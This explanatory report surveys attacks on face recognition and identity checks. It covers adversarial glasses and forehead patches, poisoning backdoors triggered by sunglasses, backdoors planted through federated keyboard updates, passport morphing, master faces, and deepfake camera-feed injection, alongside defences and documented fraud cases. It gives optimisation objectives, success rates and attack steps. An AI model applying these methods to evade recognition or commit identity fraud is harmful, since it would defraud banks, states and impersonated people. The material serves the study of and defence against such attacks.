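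Inspecting updates does not always catch an attack. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained their malicious model to plant the word and to stay close to what a detector would classify as normal. Honest updates vary widely because people write differently, which makes a malicious update easier to hide. A strict detector might also reject updates from people with unusual vocabularies, whose text federated learning is supposed to include.

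Secure aggregation also makes clipping harder to enforce. If each phone clips its own update before hiding it, a hacked phone can skip the clipping. The system can require a cryptographic proof that the update is within the limit, or clip it inside a trusted execution environment, but both add overhead and complexity.

Where the system does enforce clipping, it limits both how much the model can learn from one person's text and how much one phone can plant. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that clipping and noise only partly reduced their backdoor's success and also made the model less accurate. An attacker with many phones can combine the contributions each one is allowed. Google could also test a new model for unwanted suggestions before releasing it, by entering phrases about products, companies and politicians. But the attacker can choose any phrase as the trigger, so these tests would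 miss many backdoors.

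## Glasses and other worn patterns that defeat face recognition

A person facing a camera can change their appearance, but can't edit the picture it takes the way a spammer can edit an email. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues showed in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016) that a coloured pattern on glasses frames could make a face recognition network misidentify the wearer.

Someone on a watchlist might wear such a pattern to avoid being recognised, which is called dodging. In impersonation, the wearer tries to make the system mistake them for a specific person, such as an employee who is allowed through a certain door. Dodging is easier because any wrong result will do, but it won't open a door that unlocks only for people the system recognises.

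### Choosing the colours

The networks in the 2016 experiments gave a probability to each person they were trained to recognise and selected the most probable one. The researchers had full access to the networks, so they could calculate how a small change to any colour on the frames would alter those probabilities. Their program started with frames of a single colour, shifted every pixel slightly in the direction that helped the attack, and repeated this up to 300 times. The process took a little over four hours on a laptop.

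A pattern that works on a computer may fail once someone prints it. When the researchers let the program alter the whole face, it fooled the network by changing each pixel by an average of only 1.7 units. Printing and scanning a pattern changed its pixels by an average of 22.9 units, more than enough to drown such a faint change. The researchers therefore confined the pattern to the frames, allowed much stronger colours, and searched for the pattern r that minimised

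Σ L(x + r, t) + κ₁ TV(r) + κ₂ NPS(r)

The first term sums L over a set of photographs x of the attacker. L is low when the network assigns the target t a high probability, so minimising it makes the network more likely to identify the wearer as the target. For dodging, the program instead lowers the probability of the wearer's own identity. Using several photographs favours a pattern that still works when the wearer's expression or pose changes slightly. The program also moves the frames by up to three pixels and tilts them by up to four degrees at each step, because real glasses shift on the face.

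Total variation (TV) measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. A pixel with value a, whose neighbours below and to the right have values b and c, adds √[(a − b)² + (a − c)²] to the total. If all three values are equal, it adds nothing. If a is 0.9 and both neighbours are 0.1, it adds about 1.13. A pattern with a low total is smooth, so it looks more natural and a camera can capture it more accurately.

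The non-printability score (NPS) multiplies together each pixel's distances from 30 colours that the printer can produce, so a pixel that matches one of them scores zero. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ set how much weight smoothness and printability get relative to fooling the network.

### What happened in 2016

The researchers first added the frames to photographs digitally. They tested three networks, trained to recognize 10, 143 and 2,622 people, using three photographs each of 10 or 20 people. Every dodging attempt succeeded. Impersonation succeeded in every attempt on the two smaller networks and in about 92% of attempts on the largest.

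Three of the researchers then wore printed frames, which cost about 22 cents a pair to print, in front of a camera. The table shows the share of each wearer's photographs that fooled the network. The last column counts only photographs in which the probability the network assigned to the target exceeded a threshold suitable for real use, 0.85 for the smaller network and 0.90 for the larger.

| People the network knew | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation above threshold |
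|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | First | 100% | 88% | 48% |
| 10 | Second | 97% | 88% | 75% |
| 10 | Third | 80% | 16% | 0% |
| 143 | First | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | Second | 100% | 16% | 0% |
| 143 | Third | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Dodging worked fairly reliably, but the success of impersonation varied greatly with the target. The third wearer needed larger frames to fool the smaller network, because the normal size failed in every photograph. He was the only person wearing glasses in the network's training pictures, so the researchers suspected it associated glasses with him.

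The test conditions favoured the attack. The wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera, in a room without outside windows, and kept a neutral expression while moving their heads slightly. Sharif and colleagues thought this was realistic for a door inside a building but acknowledged that a street camera would be harder to fool.

### From a fixed list to a similarity threshold

Both networks in the physical test had to choose from a short list of people. If the ten-person network gave the target a probability of 40% and nobody else more than 10%, it would choose the target, even though the other nine people had a combined probability of 60%. A threshold of 0.85 would prevent this, but each person's probability would still depend on who else was on the list.

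Most face recognition systems in use compare embeddings rather than choosing from a short list of people. If the wearer's picture has a similarity of 0.35 to the target's photograph and 0.30 to the wearer's own, and the threshold is 0.6, the system matches it to neither, so the wearer has dodged recognition without impersonating anyone. Success on a short list is therefore weak evidence that impersonation would work on such a system. Dodging might be easier there, because the picture doesn't have to resemble another person on the list.

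The same optimisation can attack embeddings if the program lowers or raises the similarity between two embeddings instead of the class probability. An attacker without access to the real network can optimise the pattern on a substitute and hope that it transfers. According to *FACESEC*, a framework for testing both kinds of system, knowing the target network's design helps such an attacker significantly more than knowing its training data.

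In 2016 Sharif and colleagues also tried a commercial service, Face++, without knowing how it worked. They trained it to recognise ten people, then repeatedly adjusted the frames using the confidence scores it returned. All four impersonations succeeded, each taking an average of 25 to 134 queries. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) correctly describes this as impersonation in a commercial system, but the researchers only edited digital pictures and never wore those glasses.

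### Making the glasses look ordinary

The first printed frames were rather conspicuous. *Invisible Mask* (2018) criticised them for this and for needing a new pair for each target, and used infrared light instead.

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018), in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, partly addressed both problems. They trained a second network on real glasses designs to produce similar patterns that also fooled face recognition. Three people wore the glasses to test them on four networks, each of which could recognize either 10 or 143 people. On average, dodging worked in 97% of video frames, compared with 67% for the 2016 method, and impersonation worked in 68%, compared with 31%.

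The impersonation figure overstates how well the method works, because the researchers replaced a target when the glasses failed and went through 22 targets to get 12 results. If only frames above a practical confidence threshold count, the 12 results average about 37%.

Ten patterns let over 90% of people dodge recognition in digital tests, even though the program designed the patterns without their photographs. An attacker might therefore be able to use ready-made glasses. But a pattern that fools one network may not fool another. Of the video frames that fooled the VGG network, 44% to 52% also fooled OpenFace, while only 20% to 28% of those that fooled OpenFace also fooled VGG. An attacker who doesn't know the target system can't tell in advance which rate to expect.

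### Hats, stickers and make-up

Researchers soon tried items other than glasses. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020) describes a cap with small infrared lights in its peak, and stickers on glasses or the forehead that fooled ArcFace, a widely used research network. Another attack, AdvHat, put a sticker on a hat. According to *Face De-Identification* (2026), AdvSticker uses ordinary decorative stickers and searches for the best place and angle to wear them.

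Make-up can defeat face recognition without any optimised pattern. *Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts* (2022) cites studies in which make-up reduced recognition accuracy, and others in which skilled make-up let people impersonate someone else. Guards also have a harder time objecting to make-up than to a printed patch.

Attacks that use projected light need more equipment than worn patterns do. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) reviews a study in which researchers used a camera and projector to attack two open-source face recognition systems and one commercial one, with a pool of 50 people.

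*Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (2023) describes 3D-printed pieces worn on the face to impersonate someone else. The pieces fooled two commercial recognition services, a phone and an access control system, and often passed commercial tests meant to detect fake faces. These results are stronger evidence about real products than the first glasses experiments, but they predate today's systems. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) notes that physical attacks still often require special equipment, manufacturing or a design made for one particular person.

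### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) designed a grey forehead patch without looking inside the network they tested it on, ArcFace. Their program added blurred blobs to a blank patch. In each round it tried about 32 blobs and kept the one that most reduced the similarity between two photographs of the same person. The paper reports a total of about 10,000 queries in one place and 20,000 in another.

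The researchers then tested the finished patch on FaceNet, a network the program had never queried. The table shows how often each kind of patch prevented a match in digital tests on a standard set of photographs.

| Patch on the forehead | ArcFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Part of another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% |
| Optimised pattern | 80.7% | 86.4% |

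Optimising the pattern produced nearly all of the effect on ArcFace. On FaceNet, most of the effect came from an image of part of another person's forehead, so the 86.4% result is due less to the optimised pattern transferring between models than it first appears.

Ten people then wore the printed patch while walking towards a camera. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of video frames and FaceNet in 92% to 99%. The researchers give no results for people wearing an ordinary patch, so the test doesn't show how much the pattern mattered. They describe the test as indoor only but list outdoor results. They did not try any commercial system, and ArcFace and FaceNet are both older than the products a police force or airport would buy today.

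In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial camera using patterns displayed on a phone rather than worn. Five volunteers held the phone near their mouths, and each tried five patterns five times. The patterns were optimised on three research networks, including ArcFace. The better of two versions of the attack made the camera misidentify volunteers in 56% of trials and the other in 48%, while three earlier attacks shown on the same screen did so in 24% to 28%. The camera still recognised volunteers when the the phone showed a blank screen or a random pattern, so covering the face with the phone was not enough to cause the errors.

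This is good evidence that patterns can transfer to a commercial product, but the product recognised the volunteers in nearly half the trials. The researchers tested only one camera, and their patterns lowered Face++'s similarity score only slightly more than the earlier attacks did. Someone avoiding a watchlist would also have to keep the phone in the right place for as long as the camera could see them.

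*Ghost Attack* (2026) uses an old stage illusion. A sheet of clear glass between the person and the camera reflects another face shown on a mobile device, so the camera records a mixture of the two. The researchers report that this can fool face recognition and tests for fake faces at the same time. The attacker must be able to approach the camera and cover it with glass, which might be possible at an unattended terminal but not with a camera above a street.

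### Ordinary glasses as a hidden trigger

Glasses can also defeat face recognition if an attacker has trained the network to respond to them. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, pasted the same purple sunglasses onto pictures of many people and labelled every picture with one target's name. A network trained on these pictures identified other people in those sunglasses as the target.

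This attack is a backdoor, so the attacker needs access to the training data but doesn't have to know the network's design. The glasses can be an ordinary pair from a shop, and anyone who knows they trigger the backdoor can wear them.

Adding 57 poisoned pictures to about 600,000 gave a success rate of around 90%. The collection covered 1,283 people, with fewer than 500 pictures each on average, so the poisoned pictures would make up roughly a tenth of those labelled as a typical target, despite being a tiny share of the whole. The network's accuracy on ordinary faces stayed at about 98%, and other glasses did not trigger the backdoor. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) reproduced the attack with a 100% success rate to test the repair method that researchers later used on poisoned code models.

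The physical test gave less consistent results. Five people wore real sunglasses and reading glasses and posed at five angles. With 40 poisoned pictures, the sunglasses worked at every angle for two of the five. For the other three, they still failed at some angles after the researchers added 200 poisoned pictures. Reading glasses worked less well, probably because they cover less of the face.

Chen and colleagues tried three defences. Counting the pictures of each person didn't reveal the target, because the numbers already varied widely. Discarding the 5% of pictures that differed most from the average removed none of the poisoned ones. The third defence started from a network trained on clean faces and retrained only its last layer on the poisoned data. This made the attack harder, but it still succeeded 93% of the time with 230 poisoned pictures.

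These networks also matched each face to one of a fixed list of people. In a system that compares embeddings, an organisation can add a new employee without retraining the network, so an attacker would have to tamper with the developer's training data rather than the organisation's own photographs. An insider who controls the employee photographs could more simply store their own picture under somebody else's name.

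### Defences against worn patterns

In adversarial training, developers add attack pictures labeled with the correct names to the training data. Like retraining a spam filter on padded messages, this is weak against tricks missing from the examples. In 2018 Sharif and colleagues noted that the leading methods protected only against specific kinds of change, such as small alterations to each pixel. Glasses make large changes to a small area. Developers can generate patterned glasses for training too, but an attacker may then switch to a hat or a forehead patch.

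A separate detector can look for unusual patterns before the system accepts a match. Sharif and colleagues trained one that caught every attack picture and raised no false alarms when tested on people it had not been trained on. They then designed new glasses to fool both the detector and the face recognition network. Dodging still succeeded in every digital test, and impersonation in at least 90%. But they had full access to the detector. Designing glasses to fool a secret detector would be harder, although in real use it would have to avoid flagging sunglasses, plasters and patterned scarves.

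Requiring several pictures to match helps most against impersonation that often fails. If each attempt has an independent 16% chance of success, like the weaker results in 2016, someone allowed five attempts has a 58% chance of succeeding at least once. If the system instead requires three matches in a row, the chance falls to 0.4%. But someone who succeeds 88% of the time would still pass that test 68% of the time.

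Taking repeated pictures from the same position helps less against dodging. In seven of the 12 dodging tests in 2018, the network did not recognise the wearer in any frame. Cameras at different angles might help more, but that also depends on the network. Turning the head ten degrees up or down roughly halved the attacker's odds of success against VGG and tripled them against OpenFace.

Human supervision works well against impersonation if a guard can see both the person and the matched photograph. In 2016 one network mistook a 41-year-old man for the actress Milla Jovovich, an error any guard would notice. Dodging raises no alert, so the guard would have to find the glasses themselves suspicious. Sharif and colleagues showed 301 people pictures of frames, and the participants judged 45% of the patterns printed for the attacks to be real designs, compared with 61% of the real ones. The pictures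 were flat and showed only the frames, so the study doesn't show whether a guard would notice printed paper stuck to somebody's glasses.

### Masks, photographs and what criminals need

Holding up a photograph of the target, or wearing a mask of their face, is a presentation attack that needs no optimisation. Sharif and colleagues argued that liveness checks, which test whether a real person is present, could stop most such attacks. Patterned glasses are better at passing these checks because the wearer's face is real and moves naturally.

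Recent tests support this argument for photographs but not for good masks. *UiAs* (2026) reports tests on 12 popular phone and tablet models from four manufacturers. An attacker wearing a realistic 3D mask of the owner unlocked them in 64% of attempts on average, with rates ranging from 37% to 83%. Flat imitations failed on all of them. The researchers were proposing a new defence, so they had a reason to show that existing ones were weak, but they tested products that people actually use.

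Masks require more skill than photographs and more information about the target's face. *Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Face Biometrics and Recent Advances* (2021) explains that software can build a 3D model from two or more pictures, which may be enough to fool many standard systems but probably not the best 3D ones. Some companies make masks from such models. A thief with a stolen phone might find getting a mask made easier than optimising a pattern for a network they can't inspect. A fraudster facing a remote identity check may be able to replace the camera's video.

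These laboratory studies don't show whether criminals have used optimised patterns, but they suggest that few would need to. A burglar can avoid recognition by wearing a hood and an ordinary face covering. An optimised pattern is more useful to somebody who must show their face without attracting attention, such as a wanted person walking past a police camera. That person would have to rely on a pattern designed using a different network and couldn't test it on the one the police use. They might find out that it had failed only when the police stopped them.

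## One photograph that matches more than one person

Tampering with the stored photograph has to work only once, while a pattern worn to fool the camera has to work every time the wearer walks past. Passports are open to this kind of tampering because many countries let applicants supply their own picture. If that picture is a morph, a blend of two people's faces, both people may be able to travel on one genuine passport.

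*The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014) introduced the idea with a story about a wanted man who finds a cheap flight, realises the police will arrest him if he uses his own passport, and calls a friend.

### How two people share a passport

*Morph Creation and Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems to Morphing* (Ferrara and Franco, 2022) describes the stages of the fraud. The friend, who has no criminal record, applies for a passport with a photograph that blends the two men's faces. An officer checks that it looks like the friend, and the agency issues the passport. The wanted man takes it to an airport, where an automated gate compares his face with the photograph stored in the passport's chip. The photograph must look enough like the friend to satisfy the officer and match both men closely enough to pass the software's check.

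Each stage has a weakness. The officer has to match an unfamiliar face to a picture about 3.5 by 4.5 centimetres, which people find difficult. Checks for forgery are useless because the passport is genuine and unaltered. At the border, the gate tests whether the traveller resembles the photograph, not whether the photograph shows only one person. The passport also carries the friend's name, so a search of police records finds nothing.

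In an older version of this fraud, which needs no software, the passport holder renews the document with a photograph of somebody who looks similar. Morphing allows the two people to look less alike, but resemblance still matters. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, NIST's guidance on detecting morphs, Ngan and Grother (2025) expect an alert official to notice a blend of a man and a woman.

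### Why a blend can match both faces

Suppose a and b are the embeddings of two strangers, each scaled to length 1, and their similarity s is 0.1. The system accepts anything from 0.4 upwards, so the strangers don't match each other. Now take the midpoint between the two embeddings and scale it to length 1 as well. Its similarity to each person is

(1 + s) / √(2 + 2s) = √[(1 + s) / 2]

With s at 0.1, this is √0.55, or about 0.74, well above the threshold.

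No other embedding can score higher against both people at once, so 0.74 is an upper limit. A real morph will usually score less, because the embedding of a blended picture isn't exactly the average of the two originals. It may be closer to one person or farther from both. The traveller will also look a little different at the gate than in the picture used for the blend. But the morph in this example could lose nearly half its similarity and still match.

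The formula suggests why better face recognition hasn't solved the problem. A network that separates strangers more clearly might reduce s from 0.1 to 0, but that lowers the limit only from 0.74 to 0.71. NIST's *FATE MORPH*, an ongoing public evaluation, measures the share of morphs that match both people when the threshold allows one false match in 10,000 comparisons between strangers. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, a report on a May 2026 workshop, the most accurate algorithms are still highly susceptible to morphs. Over seven years, leading developers greatly reduced how often their software failed to recognise the right person, but the software became barely less vulnerable to morphs, if at all.

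Raising the threshold to 0.75 would stop the morph in the example. It would also stop any honest traveller who scored 0.70 because their face had changed since their photograph was taken.

### Detecting a morph

A single-photograph detector looks for traces of blending, such as inconsistent skin texture or odd shapes around the eyes and nostrils. A passport office can use one to check a new application. A differential detector compares the suspect photograph with an image known to be genuine, such as one taken at a border gate. Both kinds produce a score, and the operator sets the threshold for flagging a photograph. The miss rate is the share of morphs that the detector accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of genuine photographs that it flags.

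Early morph detectors were of little practical use. Ngan (2022) presented results from September 2019 in which the listed detectors, at a false alarm rate of 1%, missed all 323 morphs that people had made by hand. Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4*, found that single-photograph detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs at the same rate. One differential detector missed at most 16% across six sets of morphs, but only at a false alarm rate of 10%, which would require an agency to investigate one honest person in ten.

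The table gives newer results for leading detectors. The first three rows come from a 2025 announcement by NIST, and the fourth from the 2026 workshop. The last two come from the German company secunet's own account of how its product did in NIST's test.

| What the detector examines | Kind of morph | False alarm rate | Morphs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| One photograph | Made with software it was trained on | 1% | Up to 100% |
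| One photograph | Made with unfamiliar software | Not stated | Can be well below 40% |
| Photograph and genuine image | Made with various software | Not stated | 72% to 90% |
| Photograph and genuine image | Not stated | 1% | About 72% |
| Photograph and genuine image | Made by hand | About 1% | 82% |
| Photograph and genuine image | Made by hand | About 4% | 94% |

The improvement since 2019 is large, even allowing for secunet's interest in reporting its best figures. But a 1% false alarm rate is high for a busy border. Suppose a million travellers pass through a gate and 100 of them carry morphs. A detector that catches 72% of morphs will also flag about 10,000 honest travellers, so only one flagged person in 140 will have a morph. NIST now ranks detectors by their miss rate at a false alarm rate of 0.3%, which would reduce the number of honest travellers flagged to about 3,000 but let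 more morphs through. At the workshop, Ngan suggested running detectors in the background and investigating flagged cases afterwards, which would test the detectors without delaying anyone.

### Unfamiliar software and printed photographs

Single-photograph detectors do badly on unfamiliar morphs because they learn to recognize the traces left by particular morphing programs. Miss rates in the 2020 tests were generally high, but a detector from the University of Bologna missed only 5% of morphs made with the university's own technique, at a false alarm rate of 1%. That result is weak evidence of how well it would detect morphs made by other methods.

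According to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*, a Slovenian team's method, SelfMAD, creates the kinds of traces that morphing leaves and trains detectors on those instead of on finished morphs from particular programs, so the detectors can learn the traces more generally. The team found that this made detection more reliable on high-quality morphs.

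Differential detectors are more consistent because they usually use face recognition to compare the identities in the two images. An unfamiliar morphing program may leave different marks on the skin, but the photograph still has to contain some of the second person's features. But these detectors need a second image that nobody has manipulated, which an office handling a first application by post doesn't have.

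Printing a photograph and scanning it back in hides small flaws and adds new ones. When Ngan and colleagues tested detectors on printed and scanned pictures, most classified nearly everything as a morph, including genuine photographs. The Bologna detector instead missed morphs it had caught in digital form, and its miss rate rose by 49%, presumably meaning percentage points. Countries that accept printed photographs by post therefore receive pictures that applicants can manipulate, and receive them in the form that is hardest to check.

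### How well people do

Ferrara and Franco cite studies in which realistic morphs also fooled human experts, and they think a passport officer would be very unlikely to question a morph that looks almost exactly like the applicant.

Psychologists at the University of Lincoln found that computers detected morphs more accurately than people did, according to *Two fraudsters, one passport* (Medical Xpress, 2019). In one experiment, participants judged whether an image showed the person in front of them, which is closer to a border guard's job than comparing two pictures on a screen.

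The University of Reading's *Man vs Machine* suggests dividing the work between people and software. If the software is very confident, a person adds little, so the agency can save its examiners for uncertain cases. In research on this approach, people and software together did better than either alone. The benefit depends on the software being right when it is confident, which is doubtful for a single-photograph detector when the morph is unfamiliar.

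### What to do with a suspect photograph

Most of Ngan and Grother's guidance concerns how to investigate after a detector raises an alarm. Staff can inspect a suspicious application photograph for flaws and read the information stored in the image file, which occasionally names the morphing program, though a careful attacker will have removed that. For a renewal, they can also compare the new photograph with the applicant's previous ones.

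They can also search for the photograph in the agency's whole database. For a genuine renewal, the search should return earlier pictures of one person with very high scores. For a morph, it may return pictures of two people, or of one person with lower scores than usual. In the invented example above, both people would score up to 0.74, while a genuine picture might score 0.90. For a first application, the search should find nobody, so a fairly strong match to an existing passport holder is suspicious. But the search can find only people already in the database, so it would miss the second person if they came from another country.

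At a border, an officer can take a new, high-quality photograph and look for scars, moles or differences in the ears. The officer can then compare the passport photograph with both the picture from the gate and the new picture, and compare the two live pictures with each other. These two should match best. If they score 0.95 but the photograph in a two-year-old passport scores only 0.60 against the new picture, the passport photograph may be a morph. If the passport is nine years old, ageing could explain the difference.

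Fingerprints can sometimes reveal that a second person is using a passport. The passport agency usually collects them in person, so the passport contains the applicant's own prints, and the second person's will not match. This check works only for passports that store fingerprints and at borders equipped to read them.

At automated gates, the face matcher and the morph detector each reject some honest travellers. Ngan and Grother suggest that an airport could compensate by making the matcher slightly less strict, though it would then accept more impostors. An airport could also skip morph detection for passports from countries that take applicants' photographs themselves.

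### Taking the photograph at the office

If staff photograph the applicant, the applicant cannot submit a morph. Ngan and Grother count keeping morphs out of the system among the most effective defences. Ferrara and Franco call live photography the most effective solution, but thought in 2022 that every country was very unlikely to adopt it. Ong-de Jong (2025), an adviser at the Dutch interior ministry, recommended it on behalf of the EU's iMARS project on image manipulation.

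Under a German law adopted in 2020, passport applicants must have their photograph taken at a passport office or have a photographer supply it digitally, according to Biometric Update's *Germany bans passport photo morphing to prevent biometric spoofs at border checks*. This requirement took effect in 2025. It removes the printed picture, but the photographer remains a possible weak point. NIST recommends that authorised photographers be trained and vetted, and that they send pictures directly and securely to the agency.

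Photo booths and phone apps are cheaper than staffed offices but easier to attack. Someone could hold a tablet showing a morph in front of a booth's camera, so the booth needs a liveness check. An app must also detect attempts to replace the camera's images. Some agencies want to keep online applications despite these risks. Biometric Update's *EU research projects target face morph attacks threatening border, identity systems* describes an EU project testing morph checks for online passport renewal.

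New rules at the passport office don't affect passports already in circulation, many of which are valid for ten years. Border gates also have to accept passports from countries that still let applicants supply a photograph, so a country's borders remain vulnerable even after it protects its own passports.

### Documented cases

In the earliest reported case, German police found a British passport in 2013 with a morph stuck over the original photograph, according to the white paper *Facial morphing* (2019). This differed from the fraud that Ferrara and colleagues described because the passport was a forgery, which a careful inspection could reveal. *Facial morphing* also says that at least four European countries later reported genuine passports issued with morphs.

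In September 2018 German activists showed that the full method worked. They blended a picture of Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief, with one of a member of their group, and used the result to obtain an authentic German passport. *Face Image Morphing* (Busch, 2022) describes this case and a more commercial one from Slovenia, where police at Ljubljana airport detected more than 40 morphs in the 12 months to September 2021. The morphs involved Albanian citizens applying for Slovenian passports, and a professional service offered a route to Canada through Vienna and Warsaw.

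Science Norway's *Manipulated photos enable two people to use the same passport* reports that European border inspectors have found over 1,000 passports with morphs. But Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing* describes a 2024 survey of 20 agencies in 19 countries in which about half the agencies had never found a morph and the others had found between one and five. The two reports may not conflict, since the survey covered few agencies and a smuggling service might concentrate on particular countries and routes.

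None of these figures shows how common morphs are, because successful morphs go unrecorded. For the same reason, the survey doesn't show that people are good at finding morphs, even though people made most of the discoveries. An agency that has never found a morph may have received none or missed them all.

### Faces generated to match many people

To make a morph, an attacker needs photographs of the particular people it has to match. A master face is an artificial face generated to match as many enrolled people as possible, and the attacker doesn't need to know who they are. An attacker could try one on a stolen phone or on thousands of accounts, much as hackers try common passwords.

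Researchers disagree about whether master faces work on strong models. Some have reported that a handful of master faces matched a large share of the people in a test collection. Critics reply that those tests used older networks and small collections, and that a face designed for one network may do little better on another than a stranger's photograph would.

The geometry of the morph helps to explain the disagreement. If every pair among n people has similarity s, the best possible embedding has a similarity to each of them of

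√[(1 + (n − 1)s) / n]

With the threshold still at 0.4 and the similarity between strangers, s, at 0.1, one embedding can match at most 15 people. If a better network reduces s to 0, the limit falls to six. But if a weaker network raises s to 0.2, one embedding can have a similarity of at least √0.2, or about 0.45, to any number of people, so there is no limit. A master face therefore depends on the network placing strangers too close together for the threshold in use.

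People of the same sex and a similar age tend to have more similar embeddings, so a master face might match many people in one group even if it matched no one else. An ordinary face would also match some strangers in a large database by chance, so a master face is a greater threat only if it matches many more people.

The attacker also has to present the artificial face to the system. A liveness check should reject a flat picture of it, and a limit on failed attempts would restrict how many master faces the attacker could try on one phone. A service that limits attempts only per account would still be vulnerable to an attacker who tried one face on many accounts.

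## False video in remote identity checks

To open a bank account online, an applicant typically photographs an identity document and takes a selfie or short video, and software compares the two faces. Because the applicant controls the phone or computer that takes the pictures, an attacker can replace the camera's images with false ones before they reach the face check. This is called an injection attack. A check designed to catch presentation attacks, such as masks and printed photographs, may miss injection attacks, and vice versa.

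### From the camera to the decision

The camera records the applicant's face, and an app or web page collects the images and sends them to a server. Software there checks the document for signs of forgery, compares the selfie with the document's photo, and runs a liveness check. The service then accepts the applicant, rejects them or passes the case to an employee.

Leaving out the forgery check, a simple version accepts a set of images x and a document photograph d if

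match(x, d) ≥ T and live(x) ≥ L

Here match is the similarity between the two faces, live is the score from the liveness check, and T and L are the thresholds. Both scores depend only on what the images contain, so neither measures whether x came from the applicant's camera or when somebody recorded it.

An attacker can send the server a genuine video of the victim, recorded on another occasion. The face matches the document photograph because both show the same person. The video also has the skin texture and small movements of a living face, because the camera recorded a living person. Both checks are correct about the video, but the service still accepts an impostor. The attacker can also alter the document photograph to resemble the face in the video, and the matcher will then correctly find that the two are alike.

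According to Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026), Chris Allgrove of Ingenium Biometrics, a testing laboratory, said false images can enter through the camera feed, the app or device itself, or the connection between the app and the remote system that makes the decision. He added that vendors disagree about which parts of this path they are responsible for. If a vendor considers its job finished once the app has processed the images, a bank that assumes otherwise may leave the connection unprotected. Ordinary encryption keeps outsiders from changing the images on that connection, but it doesn't solve this problem because the attacker owns the device at one end.

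### Replacing a face in real time

A recording can't respond to instructions. If a service asks the applicant to turn their head three times, each time left or right, there are 2³ = 8 possible sequences, and a recording would fit only one.

Real-time face replacement gets round this. A program finds the attacker's face in each frame of video, generates the victim's face with the same position and expression, and draws it over the original. When the attacker turns, the false face turns too. At 30 frames a second, the program has about 33 milliseconds to process each frame. If it falls behind, the picture may freeze or show the attacker's own face.

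The programs vary greatly in quality. Stephanie Schuckers, a biometrics researcher at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, compared face-swapping apps. Biometric Update reports that one app's output matched the intended person in every frame. Another looked convincing at a glance but couldn't copy the person's movements in real time, and none of its frames matched. Schuckers began this work after finding that most of the fakes in standard training collections did not match the people they were supposed to imitate. A detector could do well on such a collection by catching fakes that the face matcher would have rejected anyway.

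In December 2025 MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, published a case study of a full attack. SecurityBrief US's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025) reports that a team at iProov, which sells face checks, used widely available software to pass liveness checks and complete a mobile identity check under a false identity. The team worked in a test environment, so the study is evidence that the attack is possible but not that criminals often succeed with it.

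### The Chinese tax invoices

Criminals had used false video against a government service several years earlier. According to South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, a group bought high-definition photographs and personal information on an online black market and used them to pass a government-run identity check. The group used an app in place of the camera to feed a generated video to the face recognition service, according to Prompt Risk DB's *Camera hijack attack on facial recognition system*, which reproduces MITRE's case record. This let them impersonate a victim in the tax system and send invoices.

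AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, reports that two people began the scheme in 2018, set up a fake company and attacked the face recognition service of Shanghai's tax office. It also reports that they fraudulently collected $77 million. The newspaper's similar figure, $76.2 million, is the value of the fake invoices, not the amount stolen. A business that buys a fake invoice to reduce its taxes might pay only a small part of the face value, so the fraudsters may have earned far less.

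These are press and database accounts, not court findings, but they are consistent enough about the method to identify the main weakness. The service accepted images from a device whose camera feed the group had replaced. The face matcher may have worked correctly, since the video showed the person the group claimed to be. If the service had a liveness check, that failed too, because it should have rejected a video made from still photographs.

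### Forty-seven accounts at ABN AMRO

In a 2026 case reported in Security.NL's *Man krijgt celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes*, a Dutch court sentenced a 34-year-old man from Amsterdam to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended, for defrauding the bank ABN AMRO. He used manipulated images to open 47 accounts in other people's names. The court also ordered him to pay the bank more than €13,000.

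The man obtained some of the identity documents by posing as a landlord on Marktplaats, a Dutch site for private sales, and asking people who wanted to rent a flat for copies. The court could not establish how he had obtained the others.

He changed the images in three ways. Sometimes he submitted a selfie that blended his face with the one on the document, and sometimes he replaced the document's photograph with a blend of the two faces. He also put pictures of the victims from social media or an earlier data leak on their documents. The blends were morphs. Because he could change both the selfie and the document, he only needed them to match each other and didn't have to get a morph into a genuine passport.

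The scheme came to light because an account had been opened with a woman's passport and a man's selfie. Security.NL's *OM eist celstraf voor omzeilen van ID-scan en verificatiemethodes van bank* reports that the bank found the account after an internal alert led it to start investigating in May 2025. Anyone comparing the two pictures would probably have questioned them, which suggests that nobody compared them before the bank opened the account.

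The defendant denied knowing about the fraud. He said he had photographed himself for a job making AI-generated TikTok videos, and that somebody else had created the images by controlling his computer remotely, according to DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026). Because of his account, the judges postponed their verdict and ordered prosecutors to find out when and how the files had reached his phone, according to Security.NL's *Rechtbank wil extra onderzoek naar oplichting van bank met deepfake-technologie*. In the final judgment, they noted that the face shape, hair and beard in the manipulated pictures matched his, and that the backgrounds showed places where he had stayed in three countries.

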